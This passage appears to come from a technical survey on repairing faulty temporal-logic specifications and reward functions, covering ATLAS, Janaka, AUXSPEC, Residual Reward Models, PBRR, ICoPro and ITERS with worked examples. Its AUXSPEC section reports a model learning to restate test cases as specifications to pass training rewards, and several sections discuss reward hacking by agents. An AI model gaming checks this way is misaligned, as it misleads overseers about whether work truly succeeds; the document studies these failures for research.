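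For the arm, ATLAS returned φ₀ ∧ F blue, the formula the designer wanted. This example is a demonstration and doesn't measure accuracy, nor does the timing experiment that follows it. Zhang and colleagues generated 20 repair problems with a robot arm simulator. They took the good traces from the ideal formula and made the bad ones by negating part of it. ATLAS recovered an expected formula in all 20 cases, in 37 seconds on average. Flie, a learner that can't use a draft, did so in one case within the three-minute limit. But a bad trace made by negating part of the ideal formula is probably more informative than one a designer happens to notice.

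### A repair worked by hand

Suppose the designer wants the arm to visit green and then blue, without ever entering red. Her intended formula is F (green ∧ F blue) ∧ G ¬red. The arm can be in only one region at a time, and the last entry of each trace repeats forever, as before.

She labels (green, blue, –) good and (green, –) bad. The draft accepts both. They differ only in blue, so the repair has to include blue. The smallest change that keeps the whole draft joins φ₀ and blue with a single operator, which adds two edges. Only the operator U fits both labels. Under ATLAS's two objectives, φ₀ U blue therefore ranks above φ₀ ∧ F blue, which adds three edges.

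φ₀ U blue requires φ₀ to hold at every step before blue. If the arm starts in blue, there are no earlier steps, so the formula requires nothing more. It accepts (blue, red), a run that goes straight from blue into the forbidden region and stays there. All five of the draft's edges survive, including the whole of G ¬red, but the ban has no force in this run. The repair also rejects (green, –, blue, –), which the designer would like, because at the second step no green lies ahead.

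She now labels (blue, red) bad. Five formulas tie for first, each with three new edges: φ₀ ∧ F blue, φ₀ ∧ X blue, φ₀ U X blue, X (φ₀ ∨ blue) and X (φ₀ U blue). ATLAS can list these solutions, so she could read them and choose. She could also label more traces. If she labels (green, –, blue, –) good, only φ₀ ∧ F blue and φ₀ U X blue remain. The second accepts (red, blue, –), because X blue is already true at the first step. If she labels that trace bad, only φ₀ ∧ F blue remains.

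So after five labels, ATLAS would return the formula from the published demonstration. But this designer wants a different formula because she cares about the order.

| Trace | Label | φ₀ U blue | φ₀ ∧ F blue | φ₀ ∧ X F blue | F (green ∧ F blue) ∧ G ¬red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| green, blue, – | good | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| green, – | bad | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
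| blue, red | bad | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| green, –, blue, – | good | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| red, blue, – | bad | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| blue, green, – | bad (sixth label) | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| –, blue, green, – | none (she would say bad) | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| *Draft edges kept* | | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
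| *Edges in total* | | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

The formula she intended, in the last column, fits the first five labels and is the same length as φ₀ ∧ F blue. But it ranks below φ₀ ∧ F blue because it puts an ∧ between F and green, which breaks one of the draft's edges.

A sixth label, which marks the trace (blue, green, –) as bad, rules out φ₀ ∧ F blue. The smallest formula that fits the labels and still contains the whole draft is now φ₀ ∧ X F blue. This formula ignores a visit to blue at the first step but doesn't otherwise enforce the order, so it accepts a run in which the arm waits one step and then visits blue before green. The repair is an over-edit, fitted to the one bad example of the wrong order that the designer supplied. It is longer than the right formula but ranks higher because kept edges count before length. A trace that she labelled but held back from the search could expose the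 mistake, as "Testing a repair for kept errors and over-edits" discusses.

### What keeping every edge protects

With a high enough node limit, ATLAS never has to break an edge of the draft, because any formula φ is equivalent to φ ∨ (φ ∧ φ₀), which contains the whole draft. The first objective therefore only requires the draft to appear somewhere in the formula, without restricting what the repair can mean. The second objective then picks the shortest formula that contains it. The designer's intention can also be written with the draft inside, as φ₀ ∧ F (green ∧ F blue). That version has 11 edges, so ATLAS would reach it only after her labels had ruled out every shorter formula containing the draft.

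Staying close to the draft is still useful when the draft is right but incomplete. Without the draft, a search for short formulas could return green ∧ F blue, which fits all six labels with only three edges but does not ban red and requires the arm to start in the green region. Both φ₀ ∧ F blue and φ₀ ∧ X F blue keep the ban and let the arm start anywhere.

When the mistake is inside the draft, the same rule hinders the repair. Suppose the designer forgot "always", the most common mistake in the surveys of LTL users, and wrote F green ∧ ¬red. She labels (–, green, –) good and (green, red, –) bad. The correct repair inserts G above ¬red, which breaks one of the draft's four edges. Putting X in front of the whole draft, giving X (F green ∧ ¬red), breaks none, adds only one edge and fits both labels. But this formula bans red only at the second step, so it even accepts (red, green, –), which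 the faulty draft rejected.

Another gap is that the objective counts edges without recording which child is on the left. The order makes no difference for ∧, but "if p then q" has the same edges as "if q then p", and p U q has the same edges as q U p. ATLAS can therefore reverse a condition without any loss under its first objective.

ATLAS also treats every label as correct. Zhang and colleagues note that it can't solve the noisy-data version of the problem, because their modelling language doesn't let them directly control the weights of individual clauses. If the designer mislabels a trace and the node limit is high enough, the solver will find a formula that fits the wrong label.

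### Adding an explanation in words

The designer gave six labels without conveying the order, though she could have just said "Go to green first, then to blue." In *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations*, Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024) built Janaka, a tool that learns a formula from example runs and a written explanation like this one. Janaka starts without a draft and uses no bad traces, so it isn't a repair method in the sense used here, but a repair could use an explanation in much the same way.

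A basic example is a run of three steps with p true at each. G p, F p and p ∧ X p ∧ X X p all explain it. Janaka scores how well a formula fits a run, and one of its two scoring rules discounts later steps. With a discount of 0.9 per step and no penalty for nested operators, the third formula scores 0.81 and the other two score 1. The score thus ranks the clumsy formula lower but doesn't separate "always" (G p) from "eventually" (F p), which the designer can do by saying which one she meant.

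Janaka works in three stages:

1. A language model reads the runs, the explanation and some notes on LTL syntax, and proposes several formulas.
2. Janaka scores each formula on the runs. If the best score is high enough, it returns that formula.
3. Otherwise it takes the best few, replaces randomly chosen nodes with blanks, and has a constraint solver fill the blanks to improve the score.

One case concerns an app's session logs, where p means that a user logs in, q that the user keeps using the app, r that the session expires and s that the user logs out. The explanation is that a user who logs in always stays logged in until they log out or the session expires. ChatGPT 4.0 proposed F (p → X (q U (r ∨ s))). Because of the F, any trace with a step at which nobody logs in satisfies this formula. Janaka changed it to G (p → G (q U (r ∨ s))).

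Gupta and colleagues consider the new formula a better match for both the explanation and the logs. The first G is a correction, but the second is probably an over-edit. It requires q U (r ∨ s) to hold at every step from the login onwards, so another logout or expiry must always follow. A user who logs in, logs out and never comes back violates the formula, despite doing what the explanation describes. In the log excerpt they print, q is true at every step and the last step is an expiry, so the excerpt is consistent with the extra G.

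The cause is in the third stage. The explanation influences which formulas the language model proposes, but the score measures only how well a formula fits the runs. The solver can therefore drop any part of the explanation that the runs don't test. A repair method could avoid this by checking the final formula against the explanation.

In 12 of 17 case studies, the combined tool produced better formulas than the language model, ChatGPT 4.0, did alone. Giving the language model the runs improved its answers in 10 cases and left them unchanged in 3. Neither figure measures what an explanation adds to runs alone. ChatGPT 4.0 is also far behind current models, so the gap between the tool and a language model may be smaller today.

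Explanations can also be wrong or vague. For example, "visit green and blue" could describe either φ₀ ∧ F blue or the ordered task, because "and" can mean "and then". That explanation would help the arm's designer no more than her first five labels did.

### Freezing the parts that should not change

A designer may not know the right formula but still know roughly where the mistake is. Zhang and colleagues use this knowledge in an example about a radiation therapy machine. A safety rule, G (X-ray mode → spreader in), requires a beam spreader to be in place whenever the machine is in X-ray mode. The rule is too strict, because the spreader may safely be out while the machine switches modes, as long as the beam doesn't fire.

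For this task, a constraint on where changes may go replaced the objective of keeping edges. ATLAS could add conditions to the rule's left side with ∧ and alternatives to its right side with ∨, both of which can only loosen the rule. The ideal repair is G (X-ray mode ∧ fired → spreader in). It breaks the edge from → to X-ray mode, so a search that put keeping edges first would have favoured leaving the rule intact and adding something around it. Of 78 loosening problems, ATLAS solved 53 within three minutes, Flie solved 30, and LTLSketcher, which fills in a template supplied by the user, solved 11.

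In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) instruct a language model to follow a similar restriction. The system writes specifications for programming problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. These specifications define a program's correct outputs rather than an agent's behaviour, but they raise the same difficulty, because a model that has to make a specification pass test cases can do so by weakening it.

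Their pipeline splits a specification into sections. When one section fails, a language model sees the error messages, the earlier attempts and the rest of the file, and may rewrite only that section. Everything else is frozen, including the test cases and every section that has already passed. The instructions ask for the smallest change that fixes the fault. They also give the model two ways to decline:

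- If every repair that compiles would weaken the meaning, it returns the section unchanged and marks it "no-faithful-repair".
- If the real mistake is in a frozen section, it returns its own section unchanged, marks it "fault-elsewhere" and names the other one.

The instructions list two changes that look technical but count as weakening. One limits a "for all" statement to a range that the problem never mentions, and the other replaces such a statement with a calculation that decides it. If the model reports a fault elsewhere, or if the same error comes back, a separate language-model call selects which section or plan to reopen.

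A repairer needs a way to decline. Suppose the designer of the arm's formula freezes G ¬red, opens F green for editing, and then labels a run through red as good. No replacement for F green can make the formula accept that run, because G ¬red must also hold. For a formula like this, a solver can prove that the fault is outside the editable part, but in *AUXSPEC* the language model has to judge whether it is.

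Wang and colleagues started with 3,109 problems, of which 34.8% needed no repair and 97.7% ended with an accepted result. For the section that defines a correct output, 78.1% of the finished problems passed at the first attempt and 97.5% after at most two repairs. But most repairs addressed Lean errors, such as a misused library function or a type mismatch. Only 3.1% of the 3,852 recorded repair rounds addressed a failed test case, which is the closest counterpart to a designer's correction. The success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well frozen sections work when the specification's meaning is wrong.

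No ablation settles that question either. Wang and colleagues ablated parts of the training of their own specification-writing models, but not the rule that freezes sections. They removed the execution of test cases, the language-model judges that check a specification against the problem, or the practice in repairing failed attempts.

Without the judges, the model over-edited on a large scale, learning to restate the given test cases as the specification. These restatements rose from 1.9% of its outputs at training step 50 to 58.8% at step 150. By the end, 84.7% of its specifications passed the training reward, but only 20.0% passed the full evaluation, down from 35.8% at step 100. On Verina, a separate benchmark, 88.4% of its specifications passed when the prompt included the test cases and 52.0% when it didn't.

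The training also discourages a model from declining to repair a specification, even when no faithful repair exists. A model that returns the specification unchanged gets a reward of 0, the same as for hard-coding the answers.

Freezing whatever passed also preserves any mistakes in it. Human review and later proof attempts found specification errors in 14 of 300 finished problems, all of which had passed both the tests and the judges. Freezing the test cases carries a similar risk. In five problems, the pipeline repaired the specification by narrowing it to reject an input listed as invalid in the test cases. The input was in fact valid in four of the five.

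The part of the formula left open to repair also needs protection. If the arm's designer freezes G ¬red and lets a solver find the shortest replacement for F green that fits her six labels, the solver returns X F blue. The repaired formula still bans red but no longer requires the arm to visit green. None of her labels requires green, so only the draft's wording or a sentence from her could have kept that requirement.

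## Repairing a reward function from preferences

ATLAS can use a solver to make repairs because a short formula has a limited number of nodes to fill. A reward function may need a value for every reading of a robot's sensors, which is far too many to search. Methods that repair rewards from preferences therefore usually leave the draft unchanged and train a neural network to produce the correction term g. Many different networks fit the same preferences, so the repaired reward depends heavily on how a method limits g and on which runs it applies that limit.

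### A draft plus a learned residual

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, use a simple version of this idea. Their repaired reward is the draft plus the output of a network:

$$\hat r(s,a)=r_0(s,a)+g\big(s,a,r_0(s,a)\big)$$

The network receives the draft's value as an input, so it can learn, for example, that the draft's high values are too high. Cao and colleagues derive the method from a Gaussian prior centred on the draft, which gives the penalty form with g² as the distance. But their program omits the penalty and passes the network's output through tanh, which keeps every correction between −1 and 1. They rescale drafts whose values vary much more widely than this range.

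This cap is a different minimal-change prior from the Gaussian. Under a squared penalty, the penalty for changing a reward by 0.9 is 81 times the penalty for changing it by 0.1. The cap allows both changes without penalty and rules out a change of 1.1. It would let a repair cancel nearly all of the boat's 1 point for a repeated checkpoint. If the draft had given 3 points for a repeat and nobody had rescaled it, a repeat would still earn more than 2 after the repair.

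The drafts come from three sources:

- A person writes a rough rule. For moving an object, the rule is minus the distance from the hand to the object, minus the distance from the object to the goal.
- GPT-5 writes the reward as code after reading a description of the task and the simulator's source code. The researchers sample five versions, keep the one that runs best and never revise it.
- An algorithm infers the reward from demonstrations, 50 of them in most tasks.

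GPT-5 made a mistake that a person could easily make when it drafted a reward for a simulated two-legged walker. It added a posture score to a speed score, but the true reward multiplies them. A walker that stands still therefore gets half of the maximum reward under the draft, but only a sixth under the true reward. The network had to cancel part of this draft before the walker could learn to walk, and training took longer than with a hand-written draft that only penalised leaning over.

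In the main experiments, a program used the true reward to label comparisons between short segments of behaviour. On all eight simulated tasks, agents with a draft from any of the three sources learned faster than agents trained with PEBBLE, an earlier method that learns a reward from preferences without a draft. Adding a correction to the draft also worked better than overwriting it. In a button-pressing task, success stalled at 20% when the researchers took a reward learned from demonstrations and continued training it on preferences. Success reached 100% when they kept the same reward fixed as the draft and trained a separate network to correct it. They attribute the stall to the change of training objective, because the reward network's gradients fell almost to zero at the switch and it stopped learning.

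Cao and colleagues then trained policies in simulation, again with simulated labels, and ran them on a physical robot arm. The draft for the two harder tasks rewarded the hand only for approaching the object and did not account for where the object should go. The table gives the success rates on the real arm.

| Task | Steps of simulated training | PEBBLE | Draft plus correction |
|---|---|---|---|
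| Reach an object | 50,000 | 33.3% | 45.0% |
| | 100,000 | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| | 150,000 | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Push an object | 400,000 | 40.0% | 41.6% |
| | 600,000 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| | 800,000 | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Pick up an object and move it | 400,000 | 0% | 0% |
| | 600,000 | 0% | 85.0% |
| | 800,000 | 0% | 95.0% |

On the first two tasks, the draft mostly saved training time. On the third, PEBBLE never succeeded. The paper describes each entry as an average over 100 runs, 20 from each of five training seeds (repeats with different random choices). But 100 runs can't give a rate of 33.3% or 41.6%, while 60 runs could give every entry in the table.

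The draft also made learning less sensitive to bad labels. When the researchers flipped 10% of the labels in the button-pressing task, MRN, another method that starts without a draft, succeeded 16.0% of the time. Adding the hand-written draft raised this to 98.8%. With 15% of the labels flipped, the draft raised the success rate from 2.3% to 46.0%.

These successes don't show that the drafts were close to the intention, because the method still reached 100% on the button-pressing task when the researchers reversed the sign of the hand-written draft. The network could learn from the preferences that low draft values were good. On a door-unlocking task, the method learned more slowly with the reversed draft than PEBBLE did. The cap allows corrections of up to 1, which can outweigh a draft with small values, so it does little to keep the repaired reward close to such a draft.

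Cao and colleagues also ran a small trial in which five volunteers compared pairs of animated segments from a window-opening task, with 400 pairs per training run. Agents with a hand-written draft learned faster than PEBBLE's and succeeded more often. However, the screen showed each segment's true return as a guide for unclear cases, which a designer with a faulty draft wouldn't have. Even so, in the kind of comparison that the paper illustrates, most volunteers preferred the segment with the lower return, because a high-scoring movement can still look clumsy.

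### Lowering the run that people rejected

Most of those drafts were incomplete, but an agent that followed them still moved towards its goal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues study drafts that lead an agent badly astray, as the boat's does. Each round of their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), trains an agent on the current repair, collects preferences about the agent's runs and refits g to all the preferences collected so far.

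Write A ≻ B for a pair in which the person preferred run A to run B, R̂ for the return under the draft plus g, and g(A) for the discounted sum of the corrections along A. PBRR chooses g to minimise:

$$-\sum_{(A\succ B)\in D}\ln\sigma\big(\hat R(A)-\hat R(B)\big)\;+\;\frac{\lambda_1}{|D_{\text{right}}|}\sum_{(A\succ B)\in D_{\text{right}}}\big[g(A)^2+g(B)^2\big]\;+\;\frac{\lambda_2}{|D_{\text{wrong}}|}\sum_{(A\succ B)\in D_{\text{wrong}}}g(A)^2$$

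The first term is the Bradley–Terry misfit. D_right contains the pairs that the original draft ranks as the person did, and D_wrong contains the rest. A pair stays in its group even if the repaired reward later ranks it differently. The loss penalises corrections to either run for pairs in D_right, but only corrections to the preferred run for pairs in D_wrong.

In the boat's shorter race, finishing scores 15 and the 20-checkpoint loop scores 20. The designer prefers the finishing run, so this pair belongs to D_wrong. If g adds nothing to the finishing run and takes c points off the loop, the probability of her answer is:

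$$\sigma\big(15-(20-c)\big)=\sigma(c-5)$$

| Correction | Finishing | Loop | Probability of her answer | g(A)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 20 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Take 8 off the loop | 15 | 12 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Add 8 to finishing | 23 | 20 | 0.95 | 64 |
| Add 4 to finishing, take 4 off the loop | 19 | 16 | 0.95 | 16 |

The last three rows fit the preference equally well, but only the first of those three avoids the penalty. PBRR therefore lowers the reward for the loop and leaves the reward for the finishing run unchanged.

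Nothing in the loss penalises lowering the loop by more than 8, and a larger c even improves the fit slightly. PBRR's minimal-change prior therefore protects some runs but lets others change by any amount. This helps with the next loophole. Suppose the network can recognise repeated checkpoints and subtracts the same amount from each. The loop has 17 repeats, so c = 8 subtracts 0.47 from each, and the longer 22-checkpoint loop falls to 13.1, well below finishing. A loop now has to pass 26 checkpoints to beat finishing, compared with 22 under the smallest L2 edit to the same draft.

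Lowering the rejected run is the right choice if the draft is *optimistic*, meaning that it never gives a transition less than the intention would. Let R be the return under the intention and R₀ the return under the draft. For a pair that the draft ranks wrongly:

$$R(B)\;\le\;R(A)\;\le\;R_0(A)\;<\;R_0(B)$$

The first step holds if the person's answer is correct, the second because the draft is optimistic, and the third because the draft ranked the pair wrongly. So the boat's draft must overrate the loop by at least 5 points. The draft may also overrate the finishing run, but it can't underrate it, so adding points to that run would always be a mistake.

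Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that over-optimism accounts for most known cases of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a faulty reward by doing something its designer doesn't want. They also equate over-optimism with the harmful errors analyzed by Shang and colleagues. This is only partly right, because Shang and colleagues found that too low a reward for the best output can also be harmful. Fixing a draft with this error requires raising the reward for a good run, which PBRR can eventually do because its penalties fade over the rounds.

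### Where the penalties go wrong

The penalty on D_right assumes that if the draft ranks two runs correctly, its rewards along both runs are correct too, but a correct ranking is only weak evidence of that. Suppose the designer also watches a clumsy boat that passes only 10 checkpoints as it circles, and prefers the finishing run. The draft ranks the pair correctly, scoring the clumsy run 10 and the finishing run 15. But seven of the clumsy run's 10 checkpoints are repeats, and the draft's flaw is that it rewards repeats.

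If g takes the same amount δ off every repeat, the clumsy loop's score drops by 7δ and the penalty is λ₁(7δ)². With λ₁ = 1 and one pair of each kind, the loss is lowest at δ ≈ 0.16. The 20-checkpoint loop then scores 17.3, still more than finishing. The designer's second answer was correct and agreed with her first, but it prevented the repair from succeeding. Four preferences against the longer loop, instead of one, would be enough to put finishing first, because the loss sums the misfit over pairs but averages the penalty.

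The penalties also square the sum of the corrections along a run, so corrections with opposite signs can cancel. Suppose g subtracts 0.4 from the reward for each checkpoint and adds 2 for finishing. The finishing run passes five checkpoints, so its corrections cancel, g(A) is 0, and it still scores 15. The loop loses 8, which gives the preference a probability of 0.95. The penalty is zero, although g has changed both of the draft's weights.

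The hidden changes in that example happen to help. The reverse correction, which adds 0.4 for every checkpoint and takes 2 off finishing, also leaves the finishing run at 15. If the designer's only answer so far is that she prefers finishing to drifting about and earning nothing, this correction fits that answer as well as the draft does and receives no penalty. It raises the 20-checkpoint loop from 20 to 28. Squaring the correction at each step before adding would give both corrections a penalty of 4.8.

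### Comparing the agent with a reference policy

In each round, PBRR samples equal numbers of runs from the agent trained on the current repaired reward function and from a reference policy, which may be weak. It then collects a preference for every possible pair with one run from each.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain the benefit with a choice among n actions. The draft reward function overrates one bad action, ranking it first and the best action second. The first agent takes the overrated action, a person prefers the reference policy's action, and PBRR lowers the overrated action's reward below that of the preferred action. The next agent takes the best action, so one preference is enough. A method that updates the same way but compares two random actions includes the overrated one with probability 2/n, so it needs n/2 preferences on average, or 50 for 100 actions.

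In another small example, PBRR leaves an error uncorrected. After one correction, the agent moves to an action that is better than the reference policy's but isn't the best. A person prefers the agent's run, and the draft already ranks it higher, so the loss doesn't lead PBRR to change anything else. The best action keeps a reward that is too low, and no later comparison includes it. The published algorithm has an optional step that explores further by comparing the two policies whose difference is most uncertain, but the experiments omit it because it is intractable for complex rewards.

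### Four tests with simulated labels

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four tasks that other researchers had already used to study reward hacking.

| Task | Fault in the draft | Behaviour it leads to | Reference policy | Labels per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | Imitates governments' real policies | 6,241 |
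| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Driving automated cars onto a motorway | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Cars block the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a model of human drivers | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Pays for standing at a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered | Stays at the sprinkler | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

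They compared it with five other methods. One, from *Correlated Proxies*, trains on the draft without preferences but penalises the agent for straying from the reference policy. Two learn a reward from scratch, one with the same penalty and the other by asking about the pairs on which an ensemble of reward networks disagrees most. The last two are the residual method of Cao and colleagues, with and without the penalty. The comparison was fair to these methods, since the researchers used the true reward to choose the form and strength of the penalty and gave the ensemble method runs from the reference policy.

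After two rounds, PBRR's agents did much better than all the others on three of the four tasks. On the traffic task, they matched the agents that learned a reward from scratch. By the end, PBRR had matched or beaten every other method on every task, and its agents outperformed the reference policy on all four. Several other methods did well in some rounds and badly in others, so a designer without access to the true reward would have trouble knowing when to stop them.

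The original results used three seeds. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added six more for PBRR and the four other methods that use preferences. For each round, they dropped the two best and two worst seeds and averaged the other five. On every task except traffic, PBRR was significantly better than each of these methods in at least one round. This is a lenient standard, because each round is another chance to find a significant difference. But no other method was significantly better than PBRR on any task once it had received its first preferences.

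A program generated every preference label in these experiments by sampling from the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. PBRR fits the same model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that collecting so many labels from human experts would cost too much. The 6,241 pandemic labels compare each of 79 runs of the agent with each of 79 runs of the reference policy, and a person could rank those 158 runs more easily than judge every pair. Even so, this is far more feedback than the few corrections a designer might offer after watching an agent misbehave.

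The researchers also used runs by an agent trained on the true reward to help choose settings such as the learning rate. They did this both for repair and for learning from scratch, so it doesn't obviously favour PBRR, but a designer with only a faulty draft couldn't do it.

### Separating the loss from the exploration

PBRR differs from the residual method in its loss and in the pairs it compares, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the two changes separately. Performance was lower and less stable than with full PBRR on all four tasks when they kept PBRR's pairs but used the ordinary preference loss. When they instead kept PBRR's loss and used the residual method's pairs, learning took more preferences than with full PBRR on every task except traffic.

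The tomato grid shows why each change matters. Under the residual method, every run in the first round comes from an agent heading for the sprinkler. These runs differ mainly in how many of the three tomatoes on the way they visit, and the simulated labels favour runs that visit more. The network therefore raises the reward around that route. The next agent takes the same route, and nobody ever compares it with a run through the other half of the grid.

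Comparing the agent with the reference policy supplies different runs, but the ordinary loss then causes another error. The reference policy visits three other tomatoes, and its runs are preferred to the agent's runs at the sprinkler. The network fits these preferences by raising the reward for everything the reference policy does, so the next agent copies that policy and ignores the remaining tomatoes. With PBRR's loss, the network lowers the sprinkler's reward instead. The draft already rewards every tomato, so the agent then has an incentive to visit them all.

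The tomato task is the paper's clearest evidence for keeping the draft. The preferences contain little information about the unvisited tomatoes, but the draft rewards them correctly. Even after 1,800 preferences, the reward function learned from scratch still rewarded every entry into a square with a tomato, whether or not the agent had already watered it, so the agent stayed at one tomato. The boat's draft has the same fault in how it rewards checkpoints.

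Another ablation removed one penalty at a time. Either penalty was enough by itself on the tomato and traffic tasks. Removing the penalty on correctly ranked pairs did more damage on the pandemic task, while removing the penalty on preferred runs did more damage on the insulin task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report these differences as curves rather than scores. Using both penalties never did worse than using one, and the results suggest that a designer can't tell in advance which penalty a task needs.

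Replacing half of the pairs with comparisons between two runs of the same agent made the early rounds worse on the tomato and pandemic tasks and caused a late decline on the insulin task. On the pandemic task, however, the mixture eventually did better than PBRR. Comparisons with the reference policy seem most useful for exposing a large fault, while comparisons among the agent's own runs may help improve a policy that already behaves reasonably.

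### Other drafts, labels and references

PBRR's loss suits optimistic drafts, so its designers also tried some that they describe as pessimistic:

- On the tomato grid, the new draft gave a negative reward for three of the nine tomatoes. PBRR still came close to the best possible performance but needed more preferences than before.
- On the traffic task, the new draft left out the reward for speed. One round of preferences was enough to repair it.
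- On the pandemic task, the new draft made the penalty for critical cases 20 times smaller. PBRR again needed fewer preferences than learning from scratch.

The third draft doesn't test the intended case, because shrinking a penalty can only raise a reward, which makes the draft optimistic by the paper's definition. The insulin draft from the main experiments is a better example because it penalises good treatment for being expensive, and PBRR repaired that draft too.

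The draft has to contain some information. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the tomato draft with a randomly initialised network, PBRR did not come close to the best performance. They recommend learning from scratch in that case. Cao and colleagues found that their method still worked with random drafts, but they used different tasks and capped the correction, so the two results don't directly conflict.

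PBRR can work with a reference policy much worse than the draft. Its performance was largely unchanged when the reference policy was randomly initialised. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that a reference policy needs to visit different states from the agent, and that its own score matters less. This is plausible when the behaviour the draft rewards most is worse than almost anything else. A random reference policy would help less with the boat if it merely drifted, because a designer might find drifting no better than circling. PBRR's guarantee of doing at least as well as the reference policy also means very little when that policy is random.

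Noise in the labels matters more. In the tomato grid, the researchers divided the differences in return by a temperature T before sampling the labels. Raising T from 1 to 1.1 had no visible effect, but raising it to 2 lowered performance. If the simulated labeller judges a pair correctly 90% of the time at T = 1, it does so only 75% of the time at T = 2. The researchers didn't test systematic mistakes, such as a labeller always overlooking the same harm. More labels with the same mistake would only make the wrong repair look better supported.

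### Correcting an action or explaining a fault

A preference between two long runs doesn't show which step was wrong. In a *corrective action*, a person picks a moment in a run and names a better action for it. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) combines such corrections with a draft reward in a method called ICoPro.

ICoPro doesn't change the reward. It changes the agent's Q-function, where Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. If the person names action a* in state s, the loss is:

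$$\max_a\big[Q(s,a)+\ell(a^*,a)\big]-Q(s,a^*)$$

Here ℓ is 0 for the named action and a fixed margin for every other action. Suppose the boat's Q-function gives 20 for turning back into the lagoon and 15 for racing on, and the margin is 1. If the designer names racing on, the loss is (20 + 1) − 15 = 6. The loss reaches zero once the Q-value for racing on is at least 1 higher than for any other action.

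After fitting these corrections, ICoPro trains the agent on the draft reward again while keeping the margin loss. This spreads the effect of each correction to earlier states that lead to the corrected one. For states without a label, ICoPro uses the choices of a recent copy of the agent as labels, which keeps the policy from changing too quickly.

Jiang and colleagues tested ICoPro on Atari video games with labels for at most 1% of the agent's steps. The labels came from another trained agent. The table shows average scores for three of the games with the larger of two label budgets. In the table, "corrections only" refers to an imitation method that ignores the draft.

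| Game | Draft only | Corrections only | ICoPro | Simulated labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 707 | 790 | 1,275 | 1,072 |
| Boxing | 2.0 | 25.0 | 61.5 | 66.1 |
| Hero | 19,414 | 13,259 | 23,344 | 26,866 |

Combining the two sources clearly helped, but these results provide little evidence about repairing a wrong reward, because the simulated labeller had trained on the same reward that served as the draft. Its corrections helped the agent learn to pursue the draft's goal sooner, and the draft alone scored badly because the agent learned slowly from it.

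The trial with real people is more relevant, although it used fewer than 500 labelled actions per task. In a driving simulator, the draft penalised only crashes, and people taught the car to overtake at high speed. The car crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% for an agent that imitated the same labels without the draft. In Seaquest, where a submarine can rescue divers, the draft never rewarded rescues correctly. The agent trained with human corrections rescued 3.2 divers per episode, compared with 2.1 for imitation alone and 1.9 for the simulated labeller. People can evidently supply a goal that the draft lacks, and the draft's crash penalty can make up for gaps in their labels.

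Because ICoPro does not change the draft reward, any new agent trained on it needs the corrections too. Even the corrected agent still learns from the faulty reward, which by default has the same weight as the corrections. In a state that no label covers, the draft reward may push the agent back towards its old behaviour.

With ITERS, the method from *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (2023), a user marks a run that contains unwanted behaviour and explains the mark by indicating which parts matter. ITERS uses the explanation to generate many similar runs and trains a model to predict the user's feedback on them. It then adds the model's output to the draft reward, resumes training the agent and asks for more feedback.

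For the boat, the designer could mark the 20-checkpoint loop and point to the repeated passes. The generated runs could vary the boat's speed and position while keeping the repeats, so one mark would also cover loops she never saw. PBRR's network has to learn from many preferences that the repeats are the problem.

Her explanation then determines what other behaviour the correction affects. If she points to the boat's position in the lagoon instead of the repeats, the model may learn to penalise being in the lagoon. Three of the five checkpoints are there, so the repaired reward would also penalise a boat for following the course.

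## Setting the strength of the prior and letting it fade

Anyone who repairs a reward by penalizing distance from the draft has to decide how many corrections it should take to overrule the draft. A penalty that is too weak lets noise in the corrections overwhelm the draft's good parts, while one that is too strong preserves its mistakes. For a single reward weight, a few lines of algebra show how to balance these risks.

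### When pulling towards the draft helps

Suppose someone asks the designer several times how much reward a step on lava should give, and her answers scatter around the intended weight w with variance s². The draft's weight is w₀ = w + δ, so it is off by δ. After n answers with mean ȳ, the repaired weight is a weighted average:

$$\hat w=\frac{\kappa\,w_0+n\,\bar y}{\kappa+n}$$

Here the draft counts as much as κ corrections. The penalty form gives the same estimate, with κ = 2λs², if the distance is the squared change in the weight, the noise is Gaussian, and the misfit is a sum over the corrections.

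The draft shifts the estimate by κδ/(κ + n), and the noise in the answers adds a variance of ns²/(κ + n)². The mean squared error is therefore:

$$\frac{\kappa^2\delta^2+ns^2}{(\kappa+n)^2}$$

Without the draft, the mean squared error is s²/n. The draft makes the estimate better exactly when:

$$\delta^2<s^2\left(\frac1n+\frac2\kappa\right)$$

The table shows the error with the draft divided by the error without it, for s² = 1. Values below 1 mean the draft helps.

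| Corrections (n) | δ = 0.8, κ = 4 | δ = 2, κ = 4 | δ = 2, κ = 4/n | δ = 2, κ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 2.600 | 2.600 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.811 | 4.102 | 1.615 | 0.923 |
| 7 | 0.997 | 4.107 | 1.014 | 0.966 |
| 8 | 1.013 | 4.000 | 0.997 | 0.970 |
| 20 | 1.050 | 2.917 | 0.988 | 0.988 |

With κ = 4, a draft that is off by 0.8 helps up to the seventh correction and hurts slightly after that. A draft that is off by 2 always hurts. It roughly quadruples the error when there are three to eight corrections, which is about as many as a designer is likely to give.

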